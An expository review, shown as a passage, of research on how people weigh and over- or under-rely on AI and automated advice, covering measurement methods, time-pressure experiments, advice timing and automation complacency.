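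The ratio can be extreme or undefined when the initial answer is close to the advice. If the physician had started at 0.19 and ended at 0.16, the weight would be −3, and if they had started at 0.20 it would be undefined. Researchers handle this differently, which affects their results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports one analysis that left out rounds in which the initial answer was within five units of the advice, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. These steps keep a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but the second also records people who moved away from the advice as having ignored it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the average weight was 0.51 among people who changed their portfolio and 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were included as zeros. Both figures are valid, but comparing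 studies requires knowing which one each reports. Whether a weight of 0.6 is good or dangerous also depends on whether the recommended dose was right.

### Why the follow rate misleads

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to transfuse, and for these the simplest measure is the follow rate, the share of recommendations that a person accepts. Take an aid that gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. User A follows 76 of the right recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones, which makes 91 in all. A 91% follow rate looks like reasonable confidence in a good aid, yet User A caught only five of its 20 errors. Users B and C have the same follow rate:

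| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 80 | 71 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 15 | 11 | 20 |
| Follow rate | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 81 | 89 | 71 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.96 | 2.38 | −0.79 |

The figures for correct decisions apply when there are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation means giving the right one. User A does barely better than the aid alone, User B does much better, and User C overrides the aid only when its recommendation is right.

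The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates two things that the follow rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Response bias is how ready they are to follow a recommendation of either kind. To calculate sensitivity, a researcher takes the share of right recommendations followed (H) and the share of wrong ones followed (F), and converts each into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. Then

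d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For User A, H is 0.95 and F is 0.75. Their z-scores are 1.64 and 0.67, so d′ is 0.97. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would score 0. A common measure of bias is the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed, which is −1.16 for User A. A negative value means the user tends to follow the advice.

The formula doesn't work when someone follows all or none of the recommendations, as User B did with the right ones, because the z-score is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used the method to test whether people could recognise AI teammates, avoids this by adding half a case to each count and one to each total. The table uses the same correction, so User A's figure there is 0.96.

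Suppose User A becomes more cautious without getting any better at judging the advice. With the same d′ of 0.97, they might follow 64 of the right recommendations and nine of the wrong ones. They would catch 11 errors instead of five, but they would also reject 16 good recommendations instead of four, and their correct decisions would fall from 81 to 75. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. To catch more errors and also reject fewer good recommendations, they would have to get better at telling right advice from wrong, which may take time they don't have. If a deadline raises the follow rate, it may have made people readier to accept advice, worse at judging it, or both. Researchers can tell which only if they count responses to right and wrong advice separately.

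Those counts require many wrong recommendations. The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues planned three for each participant, and the intensive care study by Festor and colleagues used two unsafe ones. With so few, a single mistake changes a person's F by a third or a half, so studies of this size can estimate sensitivity for a group but can barely do so for an individual.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed far more data, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people from ten datasets in which people classified skin lesions, spotted faked videos and made similar decisions. In about a third of cases, the person's own answer differed from the AI's. People then switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which is low. Unlike User A, these people also leaned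 towards their own answers, and Berger and colleagues conclude that people both judged the advice poorly and used too little of it. The tasks were single judgements rather than busy simulations, so the bias may well be different under a heavy workload.

### What should count as appropriate reliance?

Raees and Papangelis found three competing standards for measuring over-reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. User A followed 75% of the wrong recommendations, but under one of these standards the over-reliance figure is half as large.

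To see why, suppose that User A gave an answer before seeing each recommendation. In 12 of the 20 cases where the aid was wrong, User A had already made the same mistake and stuck with it. In the other eight, User A was right at first, and kept the right answer five times but gave it up three times.

Ten of the studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which considers only the final answer. All 15 wrong answers count, so the over-reliance rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which considers whether the advice changed the answer. It excludes the 12 shared mistakes because, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* and other studies in this tradition, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. That leaves three out of eight, or 38%. The review's appendix gives another formula, which divides the number of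 abandoned right answers by all initial disagreements, including those in which the aid was right. If User A had disagreed with 16 of the right recommendations, the rate would be three out of 24, or 13%.

The remaining two studies take the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence did good or harm. It categorises every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so the 12 shared mistakes are included again, as "detrimental reliance". Correcting one's own mistake by taking good advice is called "beneficial over-reliance", although under the other two views this is what people should do.

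Whether to count mistakes shared by the person and the AI should depend on the study's purpose. A hospital that wants to know how often patients will get the wrong treatment has to count them. A psychologist studying whether advice changes minds has reason to exclude them, but doing so assumes that agreement has no effect. A doctor who doubts their first answer may stop looking once the AI confirms it, and a study can detect this only if it includes cases or people without advice.

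Asking people for a first answer before showing the AI's advice also changes the task. Twenty of the 22 studies asked for one in at least one experiment. In a simulation with a deadline, giving a first answer takes time and so adds to the time pressure that researchers want to study. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. Many real aids show their advice together with the problem, without asking for a first answer.

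All of these scores depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, not on whether following it was sensible. The people who judged hotel reviews in Haduong and Smith's experiment could expect to be right about 55% of the time on their own. If such a person had an aid that was right 80% of the time and couldn't spot its errors, they would do best to follow it every time. Under the traditional view, they would still be over-relying on the aid each time it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis would not call this behaviour appropriate either, since it takes no judgement.

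### What the body shows

The continuous recordings that researchers use to track workload can also give some indication of trust. Gaze is the most established measure. People who trust an automated system should look at it less, and an eye tracker can count their glances if the system has its own area of the display.

There is little evidence that people who trust an automated system more monitor it less. Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust ratings and monitoring (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none), based on two studies with 35 and six people. Workload also makes monitoring harder to interpret. Patton describes two experiments in which people looked less at the automated task as their workload rose. Their trust ratings stayed the same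 in one and fell in the other, so fewer glances did not indicate more trust in either experiment.

Skin conductance rises with sweat. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites research that links lower conductance to higher trust, presumably because people relax when they can depend on the system. But sweat also increases with stress, excitement and mental effort, and electrodes on the hand get in the way of the controls. Heart rate has similar confounds, and Kohn and colleagues report mixed results for it as a measure of trust. They advise against using either as a main measure until researchers have validated it further. In a simulation designed to overload people, a fast heart rate is more likely to come from the overload than from low trust.

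Brain recordings might measure the attitude of trust more directly than people's choices do. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* explains that two people may follow the same recommendation even though one believes in the aid and the other doubts it. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a response when automation does something unexpected, but a person can be surprised without distrusting the automation. To show that a signal reflects trust, researchers have to compare it with another measure, usually the ratings or behaviour they hoped to improve on.

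### Do trust ratings predict what people do?

Ranes and colleagues compared questionnaires with behaviour at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Their 17 participants were active-duty Army aviators, 16 of them men, with an average age of 39 and about 2,200 flight hours each. They filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation, then did four trials of about five minutes on the Army's version of the MATB. They rated their workload on a sliding scale during the trials and completed the 12-item trust checklist after each one.

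Automation was available for all four tasks. The researchers counted switching it on unprompted as delegation, and accepting an on-screen prompt that appeared when an aviator's performance dropped too low as compliance. They measured reliance as the share of time the automation stayed on. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, and the difficulty rose and fell within each trial.

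Aviators who scored higher on general propensity to trust also reported more trust after the trials (p = 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 significance threshold). Neither questionnaire predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The task and the workload were better predictors. The aviators delegated fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They accepted prompts more often when their workload was higher, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. They also tended to leave automation on longer when they had switched it on unprompted.

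Each additional 10% of the time with automation on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but with no reduction in felt workload (p = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the work didn't feel any lighter because the aviators kept watching the automation. Another possible explanation is that the aviators, who chose when to use the automation, turned to it when they were busiest, so the extra load hid any relief it gave. Randomly assigning trials with and without automation would separate the two explanations. The automation also did part of the work that the battery scored, so the higher scores are less impressive than they look.

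The aviators' use of the automation did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% reliability. The researchers suggest that both levels seemed good enough. The aviators may also have had trouble telling them apart, because reliability in the Army's MATB partly means promptness, and with a 10-second limit the two levels differ by only two seconds. Because the help was late or imprecise rather than wrong, the results are more relevant to when people accept help than to how they judge advice.

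Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, with no relationship between stated trust and actual use, but a sample of 17 aviators is too small to establish this. If a sample of that size shows a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.48, so the true relationship could be anything from moderately negative to moderately positive. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.30 only about one time in five. These figures are rough, because each aviator did four trials and the researchers used more elaborate models. But repeated trials mainly help to show whether a person's behaviour changes between trials, and they do not add people to a comparison between trusting and sceptical aviators. The study is evidence against a very strong link between trust and use, but provides little evidence about a modest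 one. Its positive findings about tasks are more reliable, because the same aviators did all four tasks and the differences were large.

Larger collections of data also suggest a weak link between trust ratings and use of automation. Patton averaged the correlations from published studies and got 0.15, with individual results ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in stated trust account for about 2% of the differences in use, and a new study would need around 350 people to have a good chance of detecting it. The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), adds that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. An experiment that improves an aid and measures only trust may therefore exaggerate how much behaviour will change.

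Part of the reason may be that people weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in their own ability. In Patton's own experiments, where people managed a simulated warehouse or watched for hostile ships, use of the automation was related to the difference between trust in it and confidence in doing the task unaided. An operator who rates the aid at 60 has good reason to work alone if they rate themselves at 80, but to hand the job over if they rate themselves at 40.

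## Does time pressure make people follow AI advice more?

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. Participants used the aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task, while the researchers varied how reliable it was and how much time participants had. Depending on the aid more improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, but worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

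A simple model shows how the same change in behaviour can help in one case and hurt in the other. Assume that a person follows the aid in a fixed share of cases, regardless of whether its advice is right, and uses their own judgement in the rest. Then

team accuracy = (share followed × aid's accuracy) + (share not followed × person's own accuracy)

Suppose that rushing lowers the person's own accuracy from 85% to 70% and raises the share of advice they follow from 60% to 90%. (These figures are invented.)

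| | With time | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 70% |
| Share of advice followed | 60% | 90% |
| Team with a 95% accurate aid | 91% | 92.5% |
| Team with a 60% accurate aid | 70% | 61% |

In this example, time pressure has no net effect on the team's performance if the aid is right 90% of the time, and makes it worse if the aid is less accurate.

The model can also separate two effects of a deadline, which are that the person's own judgement gets worse and that they follow the aid more. If a rushed person still followed only 60% of the poor aid's advice, the team would score 64%, so six of the nine points lost come from worse judgement and three from following the aid more. With the good aid, a rushed person who still followed 60% of the advice would bring the team down to 85%, and following more raises it to 92.5%. So when a team with a poor aid does worse under pressure, that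 alone is weak evidence that the person relied on the aid too much.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) followed up this research. It reports that in the earlier work, operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while operators under time pressure followed the aid and did as well or better. The new experiment varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy. The model suggests that this is because a 95% accurate aid cannot raise people's scores, however often they follow it, if they already find easy targets 95% of the time on their own.

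But the model cannot explain how rushed operators could beat the aid, because an average of two accuracies is never higher than the better one. To do that, people have to follow the aid's right advice more often than its wrong advice, which in signal detection terms means a sensitivity above zero. Some operators must have caught some of its errors even when rushed.

### People underuse good advice, even in a hurry

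In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had participants search simulated medical images for target letters, with or without a highly reliable aid. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in another. It made participants without the aid worse at detecting targets, but had no negative effect on those with the aid. At every level of time pressure, participants with the aid did worse than the aid alone.

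The researchers also used mouse movements to track how much of each image participants searched. Participants searched less when they were rushed and less when they had the aid, so Rieger and Manzey conclude that participants followed the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have done exactly as well as the aid, and these participants did worse. They must have overruled correct recommendations often enough to outweigh any errors they caught.

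*Leaving money on the table* (2025) adds that people fall furthest short of the best possible performance when an aid could help them most. In the experiment, 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid, at varying levels of task difficulty and aid reliability. Their performance fell short of the best possible strategy in every condition, but by most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Participants could have gained more from a better aid but didn't increase their use of it enough, so the larger shortfall doesn't mean that they did worse with it than with a less reliable one.

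The simple model produces a similar pattern if people follow 60% of the advice regardless of its quality. Compared with always following the aid, someone who is right 85% of the time alone then loses 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when the aid is 86% accurate and four points when it is 95% accurate.

This experiment had no time pressure, but its result helps to explain why a deadline sometimes improves performance. If people usually follow a good aid too little, anything that makes them follow it more will help, even if it doesn't improve their judgement. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be used to get people to depend on highly reliable automation. This would be a crude technique, because time pressure also makes people's own judgement worse and backfires if the aid is less reliable than its designers believe. In Rieger and Manzey's experiments, people under time pressure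 still performed worse than the aid.

### Experiments that seem to disagree

Some researchers now take the effect of time pressure for granted. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI when they write software. To validate it, the researchers had 40 people build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. They reasoned that a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores, citing seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. Because the validation depends on this effect, its result cannot also be evidence for it.

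The evidence is more mixed than the citation suggests. In one of the seven studies, the hotel-review experiment, a time limit seemed to make people worse at using explained advice but did not clearly make them follow it more. Researchers also disagree about what some experiments found. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) describe a luggage-screening study that Rieger and Manzey published in 2022. Participants had either 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each X-ray, and Salatino and colleagues say they agreed with many incorrect recommendations. But *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey, apparently the same one, as evidence that people rely on automation less when time is short.

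The clearest conflict is between three experiments from 2020 to 2024. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, the workers judged 36 more, each shown with an AI's prediction from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, but reversed eight of its correct predictions to create errors that an attentive person could catch.

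Participants disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time whatever the time limit. More time therefore seems to have helped them catch errors without making them more likely to disagree in general. The size of the effect is very uncertain because each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, so the difference between 10 and 25 seconds could be from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

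*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) also found that time pressure increased over-reliance. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and an inferior or wrong one otherwise. In the main experiment, with 316 people, some participants had a timer and were advised to spend no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle, although they could continue after it ran out. Participants who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle copied 41% of the inferior or wrong recommendations without the timer and 59% with it.

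The researchers designed this experiment after an earlier one, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. In the earlier experiment, the timer appeared and disappeared every five minutes, and over-reliance rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant. People who had worked with the timer kept up their pace after it was gone. In any experiment that gives the same person several time limits, as Rastogi and colleagues did, time pressure may carry over from one condition to the next and make its effect look smaller.

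*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) seems to contradict both of the other studies. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, and always answered on their own before seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers limited the time for studying the problem separately from the time for weighing the suggestion. Participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to weigh its suggestion. The effect of having less time to study the problem depended on the task.

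### Does a deadline favour whatever came first?

The three experiments differed in whether participants had already given their own answer when they saw the AI's advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes four ways of timing advice: with the problem, after the person's own decision, on demand, or after a delay. Rastogi and colleagues showed the advice with the problem, as did Swaroop and colleagues in the condition where over-reliance rose most. Cao and colleagues showed it after participants had given their own answer.

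This suggests an explanation based on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort and time, so people in a hurry should stop sooner and end up closer to where they started. A deadline should therefore make people follow the AI's advice more if they start from that advice, and less if they start from their own judgement. This explanation would reconcile the three results, but further evidence supports only part of it.

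Rastogi and colleagues' own second experiment, the largest of these studies with 479 people, gives little support to the explanation that less time strengthens the influence of advice that comes first. One group had 10 seconds for cases in which the AI was confident and 25 seconds for the others. Another group had about 18 seconds for every case. The first group had less time to consider the AI's confident predictions but agreed with them less often, at 84% compared with 88%. When the AI was both unconfident and wrong, the first group's extra time hardly helped, with 37.5% correct compared with 36.4% in the second group.

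People who also had 25 seconds but saw no AI predictions got 61.8% of the same cases right. The wrong advice had a large influence, as anchoring predicts, but extra time did not remove it. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that participants came to distrust the AI because they got extra time only when its predictions were weak. This is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the result, and the experiment did not test it.

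Swaroop and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because some of their participants saw the advice with the puzzle and others answered first. Among those who answered first, over-reliance rose under time pressure from 36% to 44%, which the researchers describe as a marginal increase, although anchoring on their own answer should have made it fall. Among those who saw the advice with the puzzle, it rose by 18 points. But the published standard errors imply that the ten-point difference between the two groups' increases has a standard error of about nine points, so it could easily be due to chance.

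The evidence is clearer that, under time pressure, it mattered whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. Participants with a timer copied 59% of bad recommendations if they saw the advice first and 44% if they answered first. Those who saw the advice first were also faster, taking 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 55. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 76%, because people who follow more advice also benefit from more of the good advice.

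Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the experiment tended to do so in the second half as well. Swaroop and colleagues therefore looked separately at the half of participants who over-relied most, using a group that received different kinds of help at random. Under time pressure, these participants scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did well on hard puzzles even when the advice came first, and were faster that way. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, but it suggests that asking people to answer first is worth the time mainly for those who would otherwise copy the AI.

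A newer experiment, reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), also collected people's own answers first. The 129 online participants saw pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both were of the same person. After the photographs disappeared, participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again, with no time limit on either answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

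Participants changed their answers more often when they had less time to look at the faces, on 17.7% of trials after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after ten. The opposite should have happened if time pressure simply made people stick to their first answer. Hua and colleagues call this greater reliance, but they also point out a simpler cause. People made more mistakes when they saw the faces only briefly, so an accurate system contradicted them more often.

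Their figures suggest that this accounts for most of the difference. The reported averages imply that first answers were wrong on about 37% of trials after two seconds and 32% after ten. Dividing the changed answers by the mistakes gives 48% and 46%, though these are rough estimates because they ignore the six pairs out of 78 on which the system was wrong. So when the system contradicted them, people were only slightly more likely to change their answers after two seconds than after ten. They also stuck with about half of their mistakes despite knowing how accurate the system was. Their final accuracy was below 80% at every viewing time, compared with 92.3% for the system.

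The experiment provides weaker evidence about wrong advice, because the system misjudged only two pairs at each viewing time. On those pairs, its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The differences are consistent with time pressure making people accept more errors, but they were not statistically significant.

Unlike the three experiments from 2020 to 2024, *Stuck on Suggestions* studied people who do the task for a living. Twenty-eight pathology experts, just over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated it again with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

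The researchers calculated how much weight the AI's estimate and the expert's own earlier estimate each had in the final answer. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate was 0.48 rather than 0.41, and the weight of the expert's earlier estimate was 0.50 rather than 0.57. A related measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The change is small in practice. An AI estimate 20 percentage points higher would have raised the expert's final estimate by about 8.2 points without the countdown and 9.6 with it.

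This fits the idea that people in a hurry stay closer to advice when it comes first, since the AI's estimate appeared with the image and the experts had made their own two weeks earlier. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment and found that experts relied more on the AI when its estimate matched their own earlier mistake. The countdown weakened this tendency, as one would expect if their earlier opinions counted for less. But both analyses use the same 28 people, so they do not independently confirm each other.

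Although experts gave the advice more weight under time pressure, they did not switch from a correct judgment to a wrong one more often. The researchers counted how often an expert moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, to the wrong side while a wrong AI estimate was on the screen. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without, or about 7% each. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and the researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. However, with only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, this difference could easily be chance. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the AI, because experts who estimate the same image twice do not always give the same answer.

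The results make more sense once we also consider which part of the decision the time limit shortened.

| Experiment | What came first | What the limit shortened | What people did under more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | Advice | The whole decision | Accepted more wrong advice |
| Rastogi and colleagues, second experiment | Advice | The whole decision | Agreed slightly less with confident predictions |
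| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Advice | The whole decision | Accepted more bad advice |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Advice | The whole decision | Gave the advice slightly more weight |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | Own answer | Both answers | Possibly accepted more bad advice |
| Hua and colleagues | Own answer | Looking at the problem | Changed more answers, mostly because they made more mistakes |
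| Cao and colleagues | Own answer | Weighing the advice | Followed the advice less |

People who have less time to study a problem come up with worse answers, so they have more reason to change them when they see advice. But if they also have less time to weigh the advice, they have less chance to be persuaded by it. When the advice is shown from the start, a single deadline shortens both the time to study the problem and the time to weigh the advice, and people who run out of time may have little to go on except the advice. This account fits most of the results in the table, but it doesn't fit Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment or explain why the effect of study time varied between tasks in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

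### Can explanations make up for lost time?

If people in a hurry follow bad advice because they can't check it, showing them the reasons for the advice might help. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested this with a task in which participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. An aid recommended a vehicle, and participants accepted or rejected the recommendation after either 25 or 12 seconds. Some versions of the aid were more transparent, meaning they showed more of the basis for the advice.

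When participants had 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Salatino and colleagues also report that participants detected fewer of the aid's errors. Higher transparency made people more accurate and increased their trust in the aid, but did not fully make up for the harm done by time pressure. A transparent aid can therefore still be useful when time is short.

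One likely reason is that people need time to read an explanation. A five-second explanation uses a fifth of a 25-second limit but more than two-fifths of a 12-second one. Even a short explanation may not prevent over-reliance. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, the AI named the intermediate symptom that had led to its recommendation. Participants could easily verify this, but over-reliance still rose under time pressure. The reason given for a recommendation can be correct even when a better medicine exists, and finding the better one takes more work than checking the reason.

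People may benefit more from knowing how far to trust the advice than from reading an argument for it. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, two groups had 10 seconds for some cases and 25 for others, and one of these groups also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". When the AI was unconfident and wrong, the group with this label got 43.8% of cases right, compared with 37.5% for the group without it. A one-word label takes almost no time to read, and people can use it to decide which cases need more thought. But these cases all had the 25-second limit, so the experiment does not show that the label would help someone with only 10 seconds. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.9% with the label and 61.0% without, and people who had no AI scored 61.9%.

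### When there are only seconds to decide

Two recent drone experiments used much shorter limits. Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had either 15 or four seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. In some scenarios the right choice was clear, while in others an attack would eliminate enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure. After each decision, participants saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

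The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but they analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The only factor they report as affecting attacks is the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the dilemmas. We cannot tell from these figures whether participants followed the AI more when they had four seconds to decide than when they had 15.

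Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI and when they had less time. The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it, and 73.3 with a 15-second limit and 70.8 with a four-second limit. Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that such pressure may lead to over-reliance. But people might also feel less responsible for a rushed decision because they had no time to think about it. The time limit's effect was also small, about two and a half points on a 200-point scale, and the paper does not report that it was larger when participants had the AI.

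Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, held the deadline constant and varied when the advice arrived. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed a dark landscape from a moving drone. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, and participants had 2.5 seconds to decide whether the object was a target. The marker's colour showed the AI's classification. In some blocks the colour appeared immediately and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

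When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with instant advice and 61.1% with delayed advice. When the AI was right, they were right 87.1% and 90.3% of the time, respectively. Weighting these by how often each AI was right gives overall accuracies of about 79% and 87%. Participants with instant advice did about as well as their AI would have done alone. Those with delayed advice did better than the instant-advice group but slightly worse than their own AI would have done alone.

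Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice caused "blind compliance", whereas a delay gave people time to form their own impression first. Their explanation of the delay's effect agrees with the evidence that people over-rely less when they answer before seeing the advice. However, "blind compliance" is too strong, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who complied blindly would have been wrong every time the AI was. Participants were right in half of those cases, which could mean that they followed the AI half of the time or that many of them were guessing.

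The experiment also changed the speed and accuracy of the advice together, so it cannot fully separate their effects. If participants had noticed that the instant AI was less accurate, they should have been more sceptical of it, so the difference in accuracy probably does not explain why they accepted more of its errors. The deadline might explain it, because a colour that appears after 1.6 seconds leaves only 0.9 seconds to respond. Some participants may have answered before they saw the colour, as many clinicians did in the trauma experiment. A delay could therefore reduce over-reliance by making the advice arrive too late to affect people's decisions, which would also stop them from benefiting when it was right.

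The paper describes its design inconsistently, which adds to the uncertainty. According to one part, every trial had the same high workload and the blocks differed in the type of AI. According to another, the blocks alternated between low and high workload. If both the AI and the workload changed, the workload could account for some of the difference.

Baker and colleagues also combined their participants' answers into simulated teams. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight reached 74.1% accuracy with instant advice and 100% with delayed advice. Adding people to a team helps when they make different mistakes, but a wrong cue shown to all of them can lead many to make the same mistake. All of the more than 11.7 million simulated team decisions recombine the answers of the same 17 people, who never worked together or discussed what they saw.

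## Do people stop checking the AI when other tasks compete for attention?

A deadline limits how long a person can spend on one decision, whereas someone with several tasks has to choose how much time to spend checking the AI, and every check delays another task. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means making an error by following wrong advice (a commission error) or by failing to act because the aid gave no warning (an omission error). A pilot who rarely checks the engine dials because the automation monitors them is complacent. The pilot makes an omission error if a reading then drifts and they miss it because no alarm sounds.

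*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. On this view, many people who follow a machine's wrong advice never take in the evidence against it. Psychologists had first treated automation bias as a fault of judgement, in which people see the evidence and follow the advice anyway. Whether people need time to look at the evidence or help weighing it depends on which account is right.

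### When is it reasonable not to check?

The cost of catching one of the aid's errors is

checking time per error caught = time per check ÷ (aid's error rate × share of errors that a check catches)

Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and catches 90% of errors. The operator then spends about nine minutes on checks for each error caught if the aid is wrong one time in 50, compared with 56 seconds if it is wrong one time in five.

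Whether nine minutes of checking is too much depends on how much harm an error would do and what else the operator has to do. An operator with no other tasks loses little by checking everything. If the operator is also steering and answering the radio, checking takes time from those tasks, and neglecting them causes errors too. A busy operator with a good aid should therefore check less than an idle one.

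Checking the AI less often becomes a mistake when people cut back further than their other tasks justify. This can easily happen if they judge the AI by its average accuracy. An AI that is right 98% of the time overall may be right only 80% of the time on unusual cases, where a check is ten times as likely to catch an error. Someone who skips checks at random will skip some of these more useful ones too.

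Even an operator who checks as often as they should will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki therefore proposed comparing people's checks with those an ideal operator would make.

### Monitoring alone and monitoring among other tasks

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who had 40 people use a version of the MATB for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while automation handled the system monitoring task. The automation missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

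After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability varied. In a later experiment with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh also found more complacency when reliability was constantly high.

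The 1993 experiment shows that competing tasks matter, but not that participants checked the dials less than they should have. It recorded which failures they missed, but did not compare how often they looked at the dials with how often an ideal operator would have. Some of the neglect may have been a sensible choice to protect their performance on the steering and fuel tasks.

Checking automation less can be a sensible choice and still cancel out the benefit of a better system. In an invented example, an old system misses 12 of every 100 malfunctions and its operator catches 80% of those, so 2.4 go unnoticed. A new system misses only four, but its operator has stopped expecting failures and catches 30% of those four, so 2.8 go unnoticed. The new system may still be worth having because it frees the operator for other work, but an engineer who tested it without an operator would expect it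 to let through only a third as many malfunctions as the old one.

### Looking without seeing

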